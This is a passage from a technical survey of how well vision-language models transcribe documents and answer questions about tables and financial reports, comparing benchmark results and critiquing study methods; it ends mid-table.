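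Complete transcription is still difficult for specialised models. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report*, from July 2026, reports scores of 87.6% on olmOCR-Bench and 74.3% on ParseBench for its best model, and describes both as the best results so far. These benchmarks cover tables and page structure as well as plain text. The developers look for errors such as missed characters, misread handwriting, skipped passages in dense text and blocks in the wrong order.

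### Handwriting and unfamiliar scripts

Researchers usually measure transcription by the character error rate, which is the Levenshtein distance between the extracted text and the true text, divided by the length of the true text. On DISCO's 500 samples of handwriting, the best OCR software had an error rate of 0.087. The VLMs had 0.171 with a general prompt, but GPT-5 mini reached 0.080 with a prompt written for handwriting. The same kind of prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate from 0.163 to 0.201.

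GPT-5 mini and Mistral OCR got about the same share of characters wrong, but GPT-5 mini got 11% of the words wrong and Mistral OCR got 30.5%. The OCR software's wrong letters were scattered across many words, while the VLM's errors were concentrated in fewer. Benkirane and colleagues suggest that the VLMs sometimes rephrased the text instead of misreading single letters. Rephrasing is harder to catch than a misread letter, because a proofreader will notice "tbe goods", but "reviewed the goods" looks fine even if the writer put "received".

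On French medical prescriptions, every method had a character error rate of about 0.65, but not all of these errors were misread characters. The VLMs often arranged the prescription as labelled fields, such as drug name and dose unit, while the reference was plain text, so every added label counted as an error.

On photographs of signs and other text in about ten languages, the VLMs clearly beat the OCR software. With a prompt written for the task, their average error rate was about an eighth of the OCR systems'. But on the 24 samples in Latin script, the best OCR system made fewer errors than the best VLM.

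How well a VLM reads a script depends heavily on the model. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) has 10,000 questions in English and Chinese, covering 23 tasks from plain text recognition to formulas and receipts. Its scores are dated, since they are for models from 2024 and early 2025. InternVL3-14B had the best average on the English tasks, 52.6 out of 100. In text recognition, GPT-4o scored 61.2 in English but 21.6 in Chinese, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from a Chinese developer, scored 68.8 and 75.3.

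The Chinese result may overstate Qwen's ability. Fu and colleagues also collected 1,500 new images, which they keep private so that developers cannot train on them. Qwen's recognition score fell from 75.3 on the public Chinese images to 24.4 on the private ones, while GPT-4o's rose to 41.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 71.4, so the private images were not simply harder. Qwen's developers may have trained on some of the 81 existing data sets that supplied the public questions, but a different mix of images could also explain the drop.

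### Odd type, turned pages and small print

Models misread unusual lettering more often, even in a familiar language. In OCRBench v2, InternVL3-14B read common kinds of text correctly 79.1% of the time, but rarer kinds, such as partly covered text and the dot-matrix print on old invoices, only 46.7% of the time. The same model's score fell further, from 90.9% to 35.2%, when Fu and colleagues turned the DocVQA images on their side. An office can avoid much of this loss by turning its scans upright before sending them to the model.

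Small print is a harder problem, especially on large pages. Under the 1,568-token limit of earlier Claude models, a newspaper page with four times the area of an A4 sheet would shrink to about 56 dots per inch. At that resolution, 8-point type is only 6 pixels high, and most lower-case letters are about 3 pixels high. The language model cannot recover letters that small, although it may guess them.

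*MosaicDoc* (Chen, Chen and Xue, 2026) tests models on such pages. The benchmark contains 72,000 images from Chinese and English newspapers and magazines, with more than 600,000 questions written by language models. The tests used a random sample of 200 images, with questions and answers corrected by people. The newspaper items average about 3,560 text tokens, seven times as many as those in MP-DocVQA, the multi-page version of DocVQA.

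The table gives the results for newspapers. The question score is a version of ANLS for lists, and the character score measures how much of the page's text the model transcribed correctly.

| Model | Questions, English | Questions, Chinese | Characters, English | Characters, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 87.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.0 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.7 | 10.2 | 37.6 | 2.7 |

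Gemini transcribed 88% of the English text but scored only 62.5 on the questions, so it must have lost many of those points after reading the text. It did worse when the answer was spread over several places on the page. GPT-4o had a more basic problem with the Chinese newspapers, since it transcribed almost none of the text.

Several models started a transcription correctly and then repeated the same passage until they reached their output limit. Qwen's English newspaper transcripts had a precision of 11%, meaning almost nine tenths of what it wrote did not match the page.

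VLMs built for documents did surprisingly badly. One of them, mPLUG-DocOwl2, scored 9.0 on the English newspaper questions. Chen and colleagues blame its method of merging visual tokens to save computation, which may discard detail on crowded pages. That is plausible, but they did not test the model with merging turned off, and its language model is also older than those of the stronger models.

### Photographs of the same pages

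Many documents reach an office as phone photographs. To measure how this affects scores, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WildDoc*, printed pages from DocVQA and two benchmarks of charts and tables, then photographed each page four times. The photographers varied the place, light and camera angle, and folded or crumpled some of the paper. They kept the original questions and answers for the more than 12,000 photographs, so any change in the score comes from the photography.

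Inspectors rejected photographs in which they could not read the answers. On 1,000 of the DocVQA questions, people answered 97.2% correctly from the photographs and 98.1% from the original scans, so the photographs kept nearly all the information needed.

WildDoc also has a consistency score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly from all four photographs. The table gives results for the DocVQA pages. The first four models are from the original study. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in August 2026, and the photograph scores for the last four models are from that paper. The scan score for Gemini 3.1 Pro is the published score given above.

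| Model | Original scans | Photographs | All four photographs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 81.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 39.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4 | 92.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 82.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 66.1 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 63.4 | 38.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were nearly tied on the scans but 26 points apart on the photographs, a difference that their DocVQA scores did not show. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro does almost as well on photographs as on scans, but GPT-5.2 scored only three points higher than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

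Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 88% of the questions correctly from all four photographs. If its errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 74%, so the errors cluster on certain questions. On the other 12% of questions, it was still right for roughly two photographs in five (treating ANLS as the share of correct answers). Taking another photograph of these documents would often change the answer, so an office could compare answers across photographs and have a person check the documents where they differ.

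Bent and wrinkled paper lowered scores the most. Across all three sources, GPT-4o lost about 34 points on wrinkled pages and 35 on bent ones, but only 9 on photographs of a screen. Wang and colleagues think the drop for screens is small because developers already have plenty of training images with the wavy interference patterns typical of photographed screens. GPT-4o lost 28 points when the camera was at an angle, because this changes the size and shape of the letters and blurs some of them. The share of lines that the open-source OCR program PaddleOCR read correctly also fell by about 20% on the photographs.

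### Repairing the image first

Carelessly cleaning up photographs before a model reads them can lower its scores. When Huang and colleagues ran five repair tools on every image, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average over pages, charts and tables fell from 83.0 to about 79, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 68.5 to about 63. A tool that flattens a page or removes a shadow can also smear the print.

Their system, DocIntent, instead asks the VLM whether it can answer the question from the image as it stands. If not, the VLM names the damage that makes the question hardest to answer, and the system runs the matching tool, such as one that sharpens, flattens or rotates the page. The VLM then compares the images from before and after the repair. If the relevant text has become harder to read, the system restores the earlier image and stops using that tool.

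| Treatment | Qwen3.5-9B, average | Qwen3.5-9B, consistency | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average | Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 68.5 | 49.7 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Five tools in a fixed order | 63.5 | 47.6 | 79.5 | 69.3 |
| DocIntent without the comparison | 69.2 | 50.5 | 83.7 | 78.4 |
| DocIntent | 71.6 | 55.6 | 84.3 | 80.0 |
| People who knew the question chose the tools | 72.2 | 57.1 | 84.5 | 80.4 |

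DocIntent came within a point of the human experts' average scores while using fewer than two tools per question. For the weaker model, most of the gain came from undoing bad repairs. But Gemini scored only 84.5 even with the human experts' choices, so better use of these tools cannot add much more.

Models that had done badly on photographs gained the most from repair. On the DocVQA pages, DocIntent raised GPT-5.2's score from 66.1 to 76.7 and GPT-4o's from 63.2 to 73.7. Repair tools have no access to the original document, so these models must have missed text that was still recoverable from the photograph.

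### Text that nobody can read

Sometimes a coffee stain or a blurred corner makes part of the text unreadable. A VLM generates each word from the image and the words it has already written. Where the image is too poor to show a word clearly, the output depends mostly on which wording is common. This often helps with ordinary prose, because the rest of a sentence may leave only one sensible reading for a blurred word. It is dangerous for numbers and terms of business, where a likely guess can easily be wrong. For example, a model might invent a due date for an invoice.

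*Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* reports that models that transcribe a whole page in one step still produce invented and repeated text. It attributes this mainly to a shortage of full-page training examples and to training methods that neglect page structure.

WildDoc cannot measure how often models invent text for illegible print, because its inspectors removed the photographs in which people could not read the answer. DocIntent does not solve the problem either, because its VLM answers from the best image available, however poor, when no useful tools are left. A direct test would have to blot out the answer and give credit only to a model that reports the text as illegible.

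## Tables shown as images

A reader can follow a paragraph word by word, but to understand a number in a table, they must connect it with its row and column headings. The table below gives a company's sales in thousands of euros. It has a stacked header, in which each year spans two columns and each column has its own heading.

| Region | 2024 | | 2025 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Plan | Actual | Plan | Actual |
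| North | 410 | 398 | 425 | 431 |
| South | 365 | 372 | 380 | 361 |
| West | 290 | 301 | 310 | 322 |

Suppose someone asks how the South did against its plan for 2025. It fell short by 19,000 euros, since 361 − 380 = −19. A model that reads both figures one column too far to the left calculates 380 − 372 = 8 and reports that the South beat its plan by 8,000 euros. If it reads one row too high instead, it gets 431 − 425 = 6. Either error turns a shortfall into a success, and a checker could easily miss it because both figures are on the page and the subtraction is correct.

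Merged cells make such errors more likely. On a printed page, "2025" would usually be centred over two columns in one wide cell, and the reader has to work out which columns it covers. Rows present the same problem when "South" appears once beside a block of five lines. If a table runs over a page break, the second page may have no headings, so the reader has to remember the column order from the first.

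Turning the table into text does not always solve this. Markdown, unlike HTML, can't record that a cell spans two columns, so a "2025" heading meant to cover both "Plan" and "Actual" ends up above "Plan" with a blank above "Actual", as it does here.

### TableVQA-Bench and the gap between image and text

For years, most benchmarks for table question answering supplied the table as text. *TableVQA-Bench* (Kim, Yim and Song, 2024) was one of the first to supply it as an image, and was built mostly by adding images to older text datasets. It has 1,500 questions on 894 images, in four parts.

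| Part | Questions | Images | Tables | Questions written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWTQ | 750 | 315 | Wikipedia, in the site's own style | People |
| VWTQ-Syn | 250 | 150 | Wikipedia, in random styles | People |
| VTabFact | 250 | 224 | Wikipedia, in random styles | People |
| FinTabNetQA | 250 | 205 | Annual reports of large US companies | GPT-4, with human revision |

The random styles guard against memorization, since developers may have trained their models on images of the original Wikipedia pages. In VTabFact, the model must judge whether a claim about the table is true, so guessing gets about half the questions right. The team dropped every table with more than 50 rows, which makes the remaining tables easier than many real spreadsheets.

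FinTabNetQA's scorer ignores scale, unlike TAT-QA's, because the models of the time did so badly under a strict rule. If the right answer is "128 million", "128" also counts.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, on images of tables and compared it with GPT-4, which received the same tables in HTML. They also tried a two-stage method in which GPT-4V transcribed the image and GPT-4 answered from the transcript. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

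| Input | VWTQ | VWTQ-Syn | VTabFact | FinTabNetQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, read directly by GPT-4V | 42.5 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4V's transcript, answered by GPT-4 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 78.0 | 95.2 |
| Original text, answered by GPT-4 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 98.8 |

On the Wikipedia tables in their original style, GPT-4V scored 25.6 points lower than GPT-4, and transcribing the tables first recovered only 2.7 of those points. GPT-4 could evidently answer many of these questions from the correct text, so most of the loss came from reading the image. On the annual reports, transcription recovered 15.6 of 19.2 points, so GPT-4V could mostly read the tables but often failed when it had to read and answer in one step. The 98.8% score is inflated, however, because GPT-4 drafted those questions from the HTML.

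The Wikipedia part has many long tables, and GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on the proportions of the image. A tall image has to be shrunk more to fit a model's size limits, which would explain much of the difference in accuracy.

These scores are now out of date. *Visual-TableQA* (Lompo and Haraoui, 2025) reports that the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 69.0%, 74.0%, 84.4% and 94.8% on the four parts when it reads the images. This roughly equals what GPT-4 achieved from text a year earlier, with a model that can run on a single graphics card. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because a language model judged Qwen's answers, while Kim and colleagues used fixed rules that can reject a correct answer for its wording.

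### What the image costs and what the text leaves out

Lompo and Haraoui also measured the gap between image and text on tables of their own. Language models wrote about 2,500 tables in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and 6,000 questions about them. The researchers gave eight VLMs the test tables once as images and once as LaTeX code. On average, the models scored 6.26 points higher with the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 2 points, from 84.3% to 86.3%, but GPT-4o mini gained 14.

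This comparison favours the code. The models that wrote the questions also worked from it, and a sample answer about origami folds refers to a colour and an icon by their names in the code, "basecolor{4}" and "oldicon{4}", which aren't visible in the image. The text in the code is also free of errors, unlike OCR output. The 6-point difference is therefore closer to what a model loses by reading an image instead of its source file than to the gap between direct reading and an OCR pipeline.

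Testing on clean renderings of tables can overstate a model's accuracy. For *TABLET*, Alonso, Miranda and colleagues (2025) traced tables from older data sets back to Wikipedia and took screenshots of the pages as they looked when the tables were collected. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these originals and on plain re-renderings of the same tables. On TabFact, the source of the true-or-false questions above, its accuracy was 70.4% on the re-renderings and 59.4% on the originals. On HiTab, whose tables have hierarchical headers, its accuracy was 8.6 points lower on the originals.

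The exact size of the drop is doubtful, because the same untrained model scores 73.9% on TabFact in another of the paper's comparisons. Something other than the rendering, perhaps the prompt, evidently affects the score more than the rendering does. The training results support the main point better. Across seven tasks, the model's total loss on original images (on a normalised scale) was 28.9 before training, 22.4 after training on re-rendered tables, and 6.6 after training on originals.

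Some questions about a table can only be answered from its image. Alonso and colleagues wrote 306 questions such as "What model is the red car in the table?" and removed any that could be answered from a plain version of the table. Reading the images directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 42.4% of them correctly, and 47.8% after the training that worked best.

### TableVista: the same problem in ten images

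*TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) varies the image while keeping the question fixed. Its creators selected 3,000 questions with varied tables and demanding reasoning from about 100,000 in 14 public data sets. Twelve graduate students reworded three quarters of the questions and wrote new ones for the rest. The average table has 15 rows and 7 columns.

A program then drew each problem in ten ways, which gave 30,000 images. Three versions imitate a web page, a scientific paper and a spreadsheet, and a fourth uses a custom design. Another four alter the web version by adding noise, distorting the grid, cutting the table into separate blocks or masking some cells. The last two put the question inside the image, one as a screenshot and the other as a simulated phone photograph. Reviewers checked that every image still contained the answer and replaced 912 that didn't.

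Yang and colleagues tested 29 models, mostly with a prompt that asked for a direct, immediate answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of them answered correctly with this prompt.

| Image | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 73.6 | 55.5 | 45.9 |
| Three other styles | 71.9–72.2 | 54.5–55.0 | 44.4–46.8 |
| Speckle, low resolution, tilt, watermarks | 70.8 | 51.1 | 43.2 |
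| Faded or warped grid | 70.4 | 54.4 | 43.4 |
| Table cut into blocks | 68.8 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| Some cells masked | 84.8 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Question and table in a screenshot | 69.4 | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Simulated photograph of the screenshot | 67.3 | 54.0 | 20.7 |

Fonts and colours hardly affected the scores. Cutting the table into blocks lowered these models' scores by 5 or 6 points, more than the noise or the distorted grid did. This variant is the closest to a page break, because the model has to connect cells with headings that are no longer directly above or beside them. Yang and colleagues call the models brittle under such conditions, though that is a strong description of a 5-point loss.

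The models' scores differed more on the screenshots. Gemma-4-26B fell from 45.9% to 29.4% when it had to find both the question and the answer in the image. GPT-5.4 lost only 2 more points on the simulated photographs, but this is weak evidence about paper documents because the images imitate a photographed screen, the condition that hurt GPT-4o least in WildDoc's tests with real photographs.

Masking cells raised every model's score, by 11 points for GPT-5.4 and nearly 20 for Gemma-4-26B. Yang and colleagues suggest that less clutter lets a model concentrate on the relevant cells. Masking may also reveal part of the answer, because annotators made sure the cells needed for it stayed visible, which makes each remaining cell more likely to be relevant.

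*Lost in Translation and Noise* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect of noise. Its benchmark, MirageTVQA, has nearly 60,000 questions on tables in 24 languages. Each table appears as a clean image and in several versions degraded by blur, skew, compression, speckle and shadows. On the English tables, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's share of exact matches fell from 25.5% with clean images to 16.5% with degraded ones, a relative drop of 35%.

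The paper's summary attributes a drop of this size to "the best models", but only one of the four models compared dropped that much. The other three lost between 5% and 12%. On noisy images, the 72-billion-parameter model also scored below the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 20.4%. This reversal suggests something specific to one model or one test run, so the 35% is a poor estimate of how much a bad scan usually lowers scores.

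### Layout and difficulty

The summary of TableVista states that accuracy falls markedly on complex layouts. The scores for web-style images only partly bear this out.

| Tables | Problems | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid | 300 | 73.0% | 52.3% |
| Table with accompanying text | 300 | 86.7% | 58.3% |
| Stacked headers or merged cells | 1,000 | 81.7% | 59.7% |
| Many rows or columns | 700 | 68.9% | 52.1% |
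| Two to five tables | 700 | 61.3% | 53.1% |

GPT-5.4 did worst when it had to combine several tables, and it also did worse on long tables. But both models scored 7 to 9 points higher on tables with stacked headers or merged cells than on simple grids, which suggests that these features were not the main difficulty.

The likely reason is that the groups contain different questions. Yang and colleagues filled each group with the problems that demanded the most reasoning, so the problems on simple grids may involve harder calculations. To measure the effect of a stacked header, a tester would have to ask the same question about the same data with and without the header.

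The amount of reasoning a problem required affected accuracy far more than the layout did. Annotators counted an average of 3.7 steps for easy problems and 6.9 for hard ones. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 93.6% of the easy problems and 47.0% of the hard ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 90.2% to 22.1%.

### Direct and reasoned answers

For five models, Yang and colleagues also collected reasoned answers, which a model gives after writing out intermediate steps. They prompted each model to think step by step and switched on its built-in thinking mode if it had one.

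| Model | Reasoned answers | Direct answers | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.2% | 51.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 72.1% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91.5% | 49.4% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.1% | 54.3% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.0% | 43.8% | 75% |

(The two scores for Qwen3-VL-8B come from separate versions of the model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason.)

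Reasoning removed most of each model's errors and put Qwen3.5-27B slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. A ranking based on direct answers would therefore be a poor guide for anyone who lets the model reason. It would matter mainly to people who turn reasoning off to save time or money.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle less with seeing the table than with doing a multi-step calculation all at once. But their audit of 100 errors made by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B seems to contradict this.

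| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Table understanding | 54% |
| – misaligned rows or columns | 32% |
| – misread structure | 22% |
| Reasoning and calculation | 29% |
| Visual perception | 12% |

More than half of the errors came from misunderstanding the table, which suggests that calculation is not the main problem. Text recognition alone accounted for 4%.

The answer depends partly on which prompt produced the 100 errors, which the paper does not state. Most or all of them probably come from answers with step-by-step reasoning. Both of the errors the paper prints in detail include such reasoning, which the direct prompt forbids. Direct answers would also be hard to sort into these categories, because a wrong number alone seldom shows which step failed.

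In that case the two findings are compatible. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 4.4% of the questions wrong. If 54% of those errors came from misunderstanding the table, that is about 2 questions in 100. The audit didn't include the 23.5% of questions that reasoning corrected, so it can't show why the direct answers failed.

Writing out its steps helps a model match cells to their rows and columns as much as it helps with arithmetic. The model can note that the fifth column is "2025, Actual", list the rows that meet a condition, and recheck an unclear heading. The gain from reasoning therefore does not prove that calculation was the obstacle either.

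The masked images are a better test because they keep the cells needed for the answer, so the calculation should be the same, but remove many of the wrong cells a model could pick. With masking, Qwen3.5-27B's direct answers improved from 50.4% to 63.8%. If calculation had been the only obstacle, they should hardly have changed. So at least part of the trouble with direct answers must be in selecting the right cells, though masking may have made that part look larger by giving hints.

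### Two misreadings

The two printed errors also cast doubt on the audit's categories. In one, GPT-5.4 had to name the business sector with the largest decrease on a certain measure. It answered correctly from a clean image. It also extracted all the right numbers from a degraded image, but it missed the word "largest" in the question and named two sectors.

The other error involves a table of predicted probabilities for male and female workers. These are the relevant figures, in percent, for periods of high unemployment.

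| | 1941 | 1946 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Women | 34.7 | 11.8 | 22.9 |

The question asked for the decrease for whichever sex had the lower probability in 1946. Women had the lower probability, so the answer is 22.9. GPT-5.4 misread 11.8 as 15.8 in a simulated photograph, identified men as the lower group and answered 16.3.

The model found the right row and column but misread one digit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis, yet they present the error as a failure of spatial alignment. If the auditors sorted similar cases the same way, the 32% for misalignment is too high and the 4% for text recognition is too low.

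The table contained enough information to expose the mistake. If the women's figure had fallen from 34.7 to 15.8, the decrease would have been 18.9, not the printed 22.9. GPT-5.4's written reasoning did not include this check. A simple program could run it on any table that includes totals or differences, and would catch some misread digits without a second model.

### Tables from forums and phones

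Models do far worse on tables that people have posted online, even when allowed to reason. For *WildTableBench*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 402 screenshots, scans and photographs from forums and other websites. The tables include timetables, rosters, price lists and medical reports. The researchers removed images whose tables were too simple, and annotators prepared 928 questions.

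The prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, and the testers used a high reasoning setting where one was available. Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.9% correctly, and none of the other 20 models reached 50%. Kimi K2.5 scored 49.9%, GPT-5.2 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 45.7%. GPT-5.2 also graded the answers. It agreed with human reviewers on about 96% of the answers they checked, so grading errors can't explain scores this low.

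These models are older than the current best ones, and they include GPT-5.2 rather than the GPT-5.4 that TableVista tested. But a gap of almost 50 points between the two benchmarks is too large to come from one model update. The tables are the more likely cause, since TableVista's are small and computer-drawn, while many of the posted ones are crowded, skewed or irregular.

Skipped calculation steps cannot be the main problem here, because GPT-5.2 got 35% of questions wrong even when they required only one cell and thus little or no arithmetic. It got 59% wrong when they required more than 30 cells. Reasoning also helped less than on TableVista. Turning it on raised Kimi K2.5's score by about 15 points, and increasing it from minimal to high raised Gemini 3 Flash's by about 8.

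Huang and colleagues sorted the errors of several models by cause. For nearly all the models, most errors came from locating the wrong cell or misreading the right one, rather than from reasoning about its value. The weaker models located the wrong cell especially often.

To see where in a table this happens, the team asked models to retrieve 2,489 single cells from 50 spreadsheet images. Accuracy was generally highest near the top left corner and fell towards the bottom right, even in the strongest models. Cells at the bottom right are farthest from the headings and row labels, so the model has to follow a row or column over a longer distance. Several models' accuracy rose slightly again in the bottom rows, perhaps because the edge of the table serves as a landmark.

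This pattern is a reason to split a large spreadsheet into smaller images and repeat the headings on each. Splitting it without repeating the headings would be risky, because the models tested in TableVista scored lower when pieces of a table were separated from their headings.

The models also struggled with questions about coloured cells or text. GPT-5.2 answered 29% of them correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro 56%. Kimi K2.5 found counting harder than recognizing colours. It correctly named a cell's colour or what the colour stood for 67% of the time, but correctly counted the cells of a given colour only 28% of the time.

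### Tables in other languages

Singh and colleagues used language models to translate their tables into 30 languages and kept the 24 with adequate translations. Qwen2.5-VL-72B exactly matched the answer key on 25.5% of the English questions but only 13.6% across all the languages. Every model did best in English. The study tested only open models, which have since improved, and its exact-match scoring is strict.

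Newer models have a much smaller gap. For *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) translated 128 questions and their images into 24 languages, including English. The images are 87 charts and 41 tables, and their numbers are the same in every language. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 81.9%. When the question and image were in the same language, it scored 86.7% in English and 77.3% in Telugu, its weakest language.

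Models with similar average scores can differ widely in individual languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4%, but in Telugu Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%.

Jiang and colleagues also kept the question in English and changed only the language of the image. All 25 models did worse than with an English image. GPT-6 Astra lost 4.2 points, or about 5 of the 128 questions, and Qwen3.5-397B lost 13. GPT-6 Astra still lost 3 points when the answer needed no translation, such as a number. Even for these questions, the model must match an English word in the question with a heading in another language, and a wrong match leads to the wrong row or column.

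Changing the language did not consistently lower scores more for tables with merged cells than for simple ones. But the benchmark has only 41 tables, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

Some of the loss may also come from faulty translations. The two reviewers were native Chinese speakers who knew English, and they relied on translation software for the other 22 languages. If a term is translated differently in a column heading and in the question, even a model that reads the table perfectly may choose the wrong column.

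## Calculating from tables and text in financial reports

Some answers about a company's accounts appear nowhere in its report, so the reader has to calculate them. Suppose an investor asks what share of Microsoft's revenue in the 2019 financial year came from its commercial cloud services. A table headed "in millions" gives total revenue as 125,843. Commercial cloud revenue has no row of its own, because the company spreads it over several rows, but a paragraph below the table puts it at $38.1 billion. The two figures have different scales, so the model must convert one of them before dividing:

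38.1 billion ÷ 125,843 million = 38,100 ÷ 125,843 = 30.28%.

A model that ignores scale divides 38.1 by 125,843 and gets 0.03%, which is a thousand times too small.

### The questions in TAT-QA

The example comes from *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), which pairs 2,757 tables from 182 financial reports with the paragraphs around them and contains 16,552 questions. About 30 finance students wrote the questions after scoring at least 95% on an entry test. They skipped tables with fewer than two relevant paragraphs nearby and wrote at least six questions for each of the rest. The questions had to be useful in financial analysis but require little knowledge of finance. The students also recorded the scale of each numerical answer and the formula behind each calculated one. One verifier checked each item and sent mistakes back to the writer, and then a second verifier checked it again.

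| Source of the answer | One cell or passage | Several cells or passages | A count | The result of arithmetic | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,801 | 777 | 106 | 4,747 | 7,431 |
| Text | 3,496 | 258 | 5 | 143 | 3,902 |
| Both | 1,842 | 1,037 | 266 | 2,074 | 5,219 |
| All sources | 7,139 | 2,072 | 377 | 6,964 | 16,552 |

About 42% of the questions require arithmetic, and one in eight requires arithmetic that draws on both the table and the text, like the cloud example.

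TAT-QA supplies its tables and paragraphs as extracted text, so it tests only whether a model can pick the right numbers and calculate with them.

The scoring is stricter than on most benchmarks. It uses exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for a text answer that shares words with the key. A numerical answer gets no credit unless the number multiplied by its scale equals the key exactly. The older scoring program that Zhu and colleagues adapted ignored minus signs, but their version marks an answer with the wrong sign as wrong. People who answered 301 of the test questions got 84.1% exactly right and an F1 of 90.8%. The team attributes the human mistakes partly to tedious calculations.

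### TAGOP, the original model

The team also built a model, TAGOP, that answers questions in four steps. It first reads the question, the table (row by row) and the paragraphs, and tags the relevant cells and pieces of text. It then chooses one of ten operators. Three return a piece of text, a cell or several of either, and the other seven count, add, average, multiply, divide, subtract or compute a relative change. If the order of two numbers matters, TAGOP predicts which comes first. Finally, it labels the result with a scale of thousand, million, billion, percent or none.

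For example, one question is how much of Microsoft's 2018 revenue did not come from devices. TAGOP should tag the total, 110,360, and the devices figure, 5,134, choose subtraction, put the total first and label the result as millions. A program then subtracts the numbers and returns 105,226 million.

TAGOP can't handle the cloud example because it predicts one scale for the result and has no step that converts the inputs to a common scale. It would divide 38.1 by 125,843 even if all its other predictions were correct.

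TAGOP had an F1 of 58.0% on the test questions and got 42.5% of the arithmetic questions right. It was good at choosing operators, and recognised 96.6% of the questions that called for subtraction. Its main weakness was finding the right numbers. Of the 100 errors Zhu and colleagues examined, 84 came from wrong or missing evidence, 9 from a wrong calculation with the right evidence, 4 from a calculation that the ten operators could not express, and 3 from a wrong scale.

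The last figure understates the number of scale errors. TAGOP's scale predictor was wrong on about 8% of the test questions. Since TAGOP got half of the questions wrong, about one in six of its wrong answers probably had the wrong scale. Most of those answers also contained another error, and the analysis counted them under that error instead. The development set contained only about seven answers in billions, of which TAGOP labelled two correctly.

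### The same questions on report pages

A year later, *Towards Complex Document Understanding By Discrete Reasoning* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduced TAT-DQA, a benchmark of 16,558 questions on 2,758 documents of up to three pages each. Most of the questions come from TAT-QA, but the model is given the original pages. A page may contain several tables and paragraphs unrelated to them, so the model has to find the relevant tables and paragraphs itself.

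TAGOP's F1 fell to 42.5% on these pages. Some of the drop came from adapting the model, which required switching off its separate handling of tables. Adding a simple method for detecting tables recovered 3.9 points.

TAT-DQA provides both an image of each page and its extracted text, and the early models relied on the text. MHST, the model introduced with the dataset, reached an F1 of 50.7% using text, word positions and a page image, compared with 47.6% for a text-only version. But the image was only 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, 11-point type on an A4 page is about 3 pixels high, so the model could have used the image to see the layout but not to read the numbers.

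The human scores listed for TAT-DQA are identical to those for TAT-QA. The team apparently reused them, although the people tested on TAT-QA did not have to find the relevant table and paragraphs themselves.

### FinQA and its programs

FinQA, another benchmark from 2021, concentrates on calculation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large US companies. For each question, the writers also supplied a program of up to five steps. Microsoft's gaming revenue, for instance, rose from 10,353 million to 11,386 million between 2018 and 2019. In FinQA's notation, the growth rate would be

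subtract(11386, 10353), divide(#0, 10353),

where #0 stands for the result of the first step. The answer is 9.98%.

Most of the calculations are short. About 59% of the programs have one step, 33% have two and 8% have more. The tables are also simple because the team excluded any with more than 20 rows or a complicated structure.

The best model in the original FinQA study answered 65.05% of questions correctly. Two professionals who had not written the questions averaged 91.16% on a sample of 200, while workers from a general crowdsourcing site averaged 50.68%. The two professionals agreed with each other on 92.65% of the answers, only slightly more often than they agreed with the answer key. Some questions therefore probably have more than one defensible answer or a wrong key, and a score of 100% is not a realistic target.

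### Language models that write out the calculation

Language models made a fixed list of operators unnecessary, because they can write any formula the question requires. In *TAT-LLM*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the open model LLaMA 2 to fill in a small table as it answers. For TAT-QA, the model writes the type of question, then the numbers it needs, the equation, the answer and the scale. An external program then recalculates the answer from the equation, and can also count listed items and compare values.

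The table gives exact-match scores on the test questions. The models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters both trained on all three benchmarks.

| Model | FinQA | TAT-QA | TAT-DQA |
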